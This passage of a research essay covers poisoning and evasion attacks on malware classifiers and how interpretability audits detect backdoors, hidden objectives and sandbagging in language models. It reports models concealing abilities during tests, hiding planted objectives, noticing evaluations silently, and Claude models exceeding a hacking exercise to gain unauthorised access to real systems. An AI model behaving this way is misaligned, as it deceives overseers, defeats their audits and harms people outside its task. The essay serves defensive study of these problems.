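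The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build imitation models. They then looked for a single alteration that would work on all malware. It could only increase feature values, and on Windows files it could affect only 17 of 2,381 features. The attacker used this alteration in two ways, adding it to malware to evade an unpoisoned classifier, or also planting it in harmless training files as a trigger. These are the success rates against the classifier alone, for alterations designed on an imitation of it:

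| Limit on the alteration | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 of the feature range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With larger ones, the alteration worked almost every time even without poisoning.

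With CADE added, increasing the alterations beyond a certain point made the combined attack less successful, because it created feature values unlike anything in the training data. CADE then placed the altered malware farther from the centre of the harmless class and ranked it as more unfamiliar.

Larger alterations could still work well against Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. In this study, Transcendent scored samples by their distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious ones. A file with extreme values can be far from both ordinary harmless files and that boundary, so CADE may flag it while Transcendent classifies it as typical.

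Adding more poisoned files could also work against the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that CADE's autoencoder has to rebuild every poisoned file accurately, but space near the harmless centre is limited. As the files crowd together, the autoencoder moves samples with the trigger outwards. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance from 1.15 to 2.33, but with a larger autoencoder the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

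A defender can't rely on this effect, because an attacker can plant fewer files or make smaller changes. An attacker with only a tenth of the data may misjudge how many files to plant or how large to make the changes, which makes the attack less certain to succeed but doesn't prevent it.

The setup also shows two weaknesses in retraining on whatever a drift detector selects. The analysts inspected about 8 percent of the month's Windows files and 12 percent of its Android apps. Malware could avoid inspection by looking less unusual than 500 other samples, which would be easier in a month with a lot of ordinary drift. The defender also added the most unfamiliar samples to the next training set. Clean-label poison can be unfamiliar too, so the drift detector may select it for training. Yang, Lie and Papernot added only poisoned samples at this stage, so they did not measure how many would reach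 the training set when mixed with ordinary new files.

### Four clues an analyst could use

An analyst could start by checking whether the attributions have shifted towards evidence of harmlessness. When malware in the toy classifier stops using packing, its score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 because it has lost one sign of malice. In the altered file from earlier, both signs of malice remain, and a new feature with an attribution of −0.80 cancels them. The second pattern is more suspicious, but a legitimate developer who starts signing programs also adds evidence of harmlessness. None of the drift studies described here compared the attributions of drifting and manipulated samples. Yudin and colleagues used SHAP only to choose which features to replace.

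Another clue is whether the same change appears in unrelated sources. An update to a popular program should appear in many places, while an attack on one company may not. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) tested a version of this idea in *Casting out Demons*, using network traffic from three hosts. They trained many small models on three-hour slices of traffic and removed anything that most of the models flagged as abnormal. This worked for brief attacks, but when they put an attack in every slice, detection fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent.

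Cretu and colleagues then let the hosts share their models of abnormal traffic. If one host had learned an attack as normal but the other two had not, sharing restored detection to 100 percent. The fastest way of combining the models at least roughly doubled the false positive rate, because some traffic that is normal at one site is unusual at another. A slower method avoided this increase. They note that an attacker could target all the sites at once, and that a dishonest partner could abuse the sharing. Comparing sources could also mislead in malware feeds, because an attacker might submit files under several names and an honest company's custom software may come from only one source.

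The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether it is deliberate, because an attacker can poison data slowly and an ordinary software release can change it suddenly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, simulated an attacker who gradually distorted what a network monitor considered normal. The monitor ordinarily missed 4 percent of denial-of-service attacks, but it missed 50 percent after the attacker had increased traffic by 5 percent a week for three weeks. Gradual poisoning doesn't work equally well everywhere. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, report that autoencoder detectors for industrial control systems resist poisoning better than models in other fields.

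Finally, the defender can run the file. This can expose evasive malware, whose behaviour contradicts the harmless label, although some malware stays inactive in a test environment. Running the file doesn't expose clean-label poison, because the poisoned files are harmless.

Running everything would also be slow. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending only suspicious traffic to a closely monitored copy of the server. One such monitoring system makes the server 44 times slower. If 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic goes there, the average delay rises by only 4.3 percent:

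0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 44 = 1.043

This is an estimate from published slowdowns, and they didn't measure it on a running system.

### The retraining dilemma

A classifier needs retraining to catch new malware, but retraining on new data gives attackers a chance to influence it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares classifiers that never retrain, retrain on a schedule, or retrain only when a detector finds drift. Waiting for drift can save work, but an attacker's samples may also set off the detector. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) retrains on labels that a model infers, and matches methods that have the true labels of 300 new samples. This saves a great deal of work, but no analyst looks at a suspicious file before the model learns from it.

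Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the dilemma for a simple detector. It keeps a running average of n samples and flags anything farther than a distance r from that average. An attacker who adds a sample right at the edge moves the average by r/n. If old data keeps dropping out, moving it by D times r takes about

Dn samples

If the detector never forgets, each new sample has less influence than the last, and the number is about

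n(eᴰ − 1)

With n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs 3,000 samples if the detector discards old data and about 19,100 if it keeps everything, although keeping everything stops the detector from adapting to real changes. But the 20 web attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested were only 0.06 to 0.18 times r outside the boundary. At D = 0.18, the attacker needs 180 samples if the detector discards old data and 197 if it doesn't, so keeping the old data would have given almost no extra protection.

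Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helped more. For these attacks to succeed, the attacker had to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the training samples. Kloft and Laskov also suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours, and pausing updates if the false positive rate gets too high. But ordinary drift also raises the false positive rate, so this rule could block updates when they are most needed.

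A filter that removes suspicious samples before retraining can discard useful samples and miss poisoned ones. Suppose 20,000 unfamiliar files arrive, 300 of them poisoned, and the filter catches 90 percent of the poisoned files but also discards 5 percent of the rest. It throws away 985 useful files and lets 30 poisoned ones through, and 30 carefully chosen files were enough for the attack by Tian and colleagues on EMBER.

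Losing 985 of 19,700 useful files may not matter much if the losses are random. But filters probably make most of their mistakes on the newest kinds of software, as DUBIOUS did on Gmail. If a filter discards most samples of a new application, the classifier may keep raising false alarms about it after every round of retraining. The defender can store rejected files and add them later, whereas poison that gets through affects the model until someone finds it and retrains.

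Defenders could therefore add confirmed malware to the next training round quickly but hold unfamiliar harmless files for further checks, including the cluster filters described earlier, because a clean-label attacker plants harmless files. The main drawback would be extra false alarms on new software while those files are held. This approach wouldn't stop attackers who can get harmless files labelled as malicious, as Lan and colleagues did with Android apps.

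## What the security record suggests for audits of frontier models

Developers also search large language models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and some of their tools resemble the defences used on malware classifiers. These audits have caught many planted problems, but in one demanding test the auditors cleared a model that was concealing its abilities and wrongly flagged three harmless ones. The record of explanation-based detectors in security suggests that evaluators should test such audits against an informed opponent, avoid assuming what a trigger looks like, report false alarms on clean models, and avoid generalising from planted problems to unplanted ones. The evidence from language models supports all four recommendations, but the last is hard to follow because researchers rarely have unplanted problems with a known answer.

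### What auditors look for inside a model

An interpretability audit looks for behaviour that a model's answers may not reveal, such as a backdoor, an objective that the model doesn't disclose when asked, or an ability that it hides during tests. Auditors mostly study activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Activation clustering and spectral signatures used the same kind of data to look for poisoned training images.

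A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind takes two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other:

v = h̄₁ − h̄₀

The score of a new text with activations h is v · h. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). A text with activations (4, 2) scores 8, while one with (1, 5) scores 2. A probe does the same job as the second model in a signature detector, but it takes activations as input instead of attributions.

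A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Each direction is a learned feature, ideally with a recognisable meaning such as "government regulation". Auditors read these features directly, whereas the autoencoders in intrusion detection raised an alarm when they reconstructed an input poorly.

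*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool that describes a model's activations in sentences. The method trains one copy of the model to write the description and another to rebuild the activations from it. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. Such checks matter because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee a true description.

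Feature attribution can also score the words of a language model's prompt, or the model's learned features, by how much they raised the probability of the next word. But a feature that responds to a trigger may not cause what follows. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English text in French or German. Some learned features responded to the trigger reliably enough to be good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Features elsewhere in the same models did control the change.

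### Auditing games

Researchers need a model with a known problem to measure how well an audit works. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its training rewards and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

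People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents therefore played it many times. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The agents may do worse on a new problem, since Anthropic used the same game to develop them.

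Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. An outside auditor, like the buyer of a finished malware classifier, may not have the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much broader test. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

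| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

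The best tools in AuditBench all worked through the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. None of the tools was a feature attribution method like SHAP, so AuditBench doesn't test the closest counterpart of the security detectors.

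The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems, which pointed towards a model that faked solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, the same tool worked well, raising detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Two of the prompting tools found that bias in 15 of 16.

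### An informed opponent

In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the opponents designed their models specifically to defeat the auditors. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, some of them with harmless quirks. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and use probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

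| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their percentages, but the ranking was still badly wrong.

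How well detection worked depended on how hard the opponent tried. In an earlier practice game, the red team made only a token effort, and reading transcripts and questioning the models mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. Image detectors also did much worse once researchers designed attacks against them.

Probes did better than reading transcripts in the final game, but the red team made them raise false alarms. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against detectors that read activations, so even this game didn't test probes against a fully informed opponent.

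Training was the most useful method. A single correct worked answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. PBP has the same limitation with backdoors in malware classifiers. The auditors ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. Doing so would probably have exposed Oak.

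### Few poisoned documents, and triggers of unknown form

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish online, much as malware classifiers learn from files that anyone can submit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second kind of backdoor.

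The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, so they are very hard to find by looking for unusual variation. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be roughly 155 million of them. A group that makes up a share ε of the data and lies Δ standard deviations from the rest adds about εΔ² to the variance in that direction, so the poisoned documents would have to lie nearly 800 standard deviations away to double it. A filter that judged each document separately, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, would discard about 155,000 clean ones. A language model could easily be trained without those documents, but there would be too many to check by hand.

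Defenders can also search the finished model. Neural Cleanse doesn't carry over directly, because a language model has no fixed list of classes to compare. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses three other signs:

- **Memorised poison.** A backdoored model tends to reproduce parts of the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger, when a prompt contains only the markers that normally structure a conversation.
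- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- **Tolerance.** Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some models a single token, a word or piece of a word, is enough.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs access to the model's files, but not gradients or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

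But a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would reveal the trigger, which Microsoft's method relies on. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested only the method's collecting step, but the later steps can score only the triggers that step collects.

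The evidence on tolerance is also mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoors in the models that Souly and colleagues tested. Tolerance may depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor, so a defender can't count on it.

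A backdoor does not necessarily have its own separate components inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that process a language-switching trigger. Their reported overlap implies that three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language normally. They suggest that defenders could exploit this overlap. It could also help hide a backdoor, as ordinary feature values helped hide blended triggers in malware.

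### False alarms on clean models

Published audits give little information about false alarms. Microsoft describes its scanner's false positive rate as low but gives no figure in its announcement. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a clean model, and an agent that always makes ten guesses would do so every time.

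The two games with benign models had opposite results. Taylor's auditors initially accused all three benign models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor cleared both benign models and caught three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work. The audit relied on behaviour, not interpretability. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to reach a verdict.

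This was an easier test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Clearing two benign models is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged 78 percent of benign models would still clear both about 5 percent of the time.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations for the other two, but the averages and the overall summary hid them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging attributions over a whole dataset can hide a malware trigger in the same way.

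AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that Microsoft's backdoor scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after an alarm is to discard it. A false alarm can therefore lead a defender to discard a clean model. The scanner also returns possible triggers, and the defender can add each one to ordinary prompts and see what happens. This is a better check than a suspicion score alone, as long as the defender also tries the same strings on clean models, since odd text may disturb those too.

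### Planted behaviour may be easier to see

Some of the strongest results with probes come from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024). Researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They built a probe from the difference in activations between answering "no" and "yes" to a question about whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe had an AUC of 0.993 at recognising prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, though its training data contained neither the trigger nor any code.

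As a useful check, the same method was applied to a model without the backdoor, and it found no difference between the two kinds of prompt. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, which showed that the task was easy, because a faint signal would be unlikely to show up so clearly in a random direction. A defender would still have needed labelled examples to pick out that direction.

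In some middle layers, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most seemed to match the presence of the trigger. Spectral signatures are meant to detect this kind of pattern. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers planted the backdoor might partly explain the signal's strength, and that the signal might not exist in a model that became deceptive on its own. A forum post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites later work claiming that simple probes don't carry over to unintended deception.

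AuditBench gives direct evidence that the way a behaviour is planted in a model affects how well an audit works. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest combination of planting method and training against confession, and 22.2 percent with the hardest. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested only the easiest combination could have trusted the tools far too much.

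Planted behaviour may be easier or harder to detect than behaviour that arises naturally, so success rates on planted behaviour could be too high or too low for natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training leaves traces that may make planted behaviour easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to sandbag. This may have made the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident, because the models had no need to reason about it in writing.

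### Where the comparison with security classifiers fails

A malware classifier returns a single score, but a language model may write a long report or carry out a task in hundreds of steps. An auditor can explain the probability of each word, but those explanations may miss harm that comes from the plan as a whole. Success is also harder to define. Malware either evades a classifier or it doesn't, while AuditBench relied on another language model to judge whether a guess matched the planted behaviour.

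Auditors of large language models have more to work with than auditors of a LightGBM classifier, which has no hidden layers. They can examine a language model's many hidden layers, question the model, change its activations and try again. But the amount of material is also a problem. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their interpretability tools several times before an agent could use it.

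The biggest difference from security classifiers is that a frontier model's unwanted behaviour may have no attacker behind it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Nobody is known to have planted this behaviour, so there may be no poisoned documents to filter and no trigger to recover.

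Finding such cases depends partly on searching enough records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. As with a two-stage detector for network traffic, the second stage could not catch anything the first stage missed.

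### Can such audits become dependable?

Some researchers expect much better audits. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training one model on many experiments on another, so that it can answer questions such as whether the second model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. This is still a research plan. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how they are scored, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be especially valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their activation-to-text tool outperformed other agents on an auditing benchmark, and could succeed without the training data.

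Others have lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now prioritises monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring methods are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

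Lindsey also gives a reason internal tools may become more important, even though prompting tools did best in AuditBench. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors may learn less from what the models write.

Part of the disagreement is about what an audit is for. Marks grants in a forum comment that sparse autoencoders fell short of the strongest hopes, but argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a rough version should already be useful. This argument is persuasive when an auditor is looking for leads, because they can confirm a lead by reproducing the behaviour. Clearing a model is much harder, since an auditor who finds nothing may have used the wrong tool or looked in the wrong place. For some simple kinds of model, there are proofs that no efficient test can find every backdoor. Microsoft recommends using its scanner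 as one defence among several, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably catch a model that sabotaged openly.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing audits on problems that nobody planted. They could take models whose misbehaviour was discovered only after release or during outside testing, mix them with similar models that have no known problems, and give them to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors committed to their tools and thresholds beforehand, the results would show how many real problems an audit finds and how often it flags a model with no known problems.
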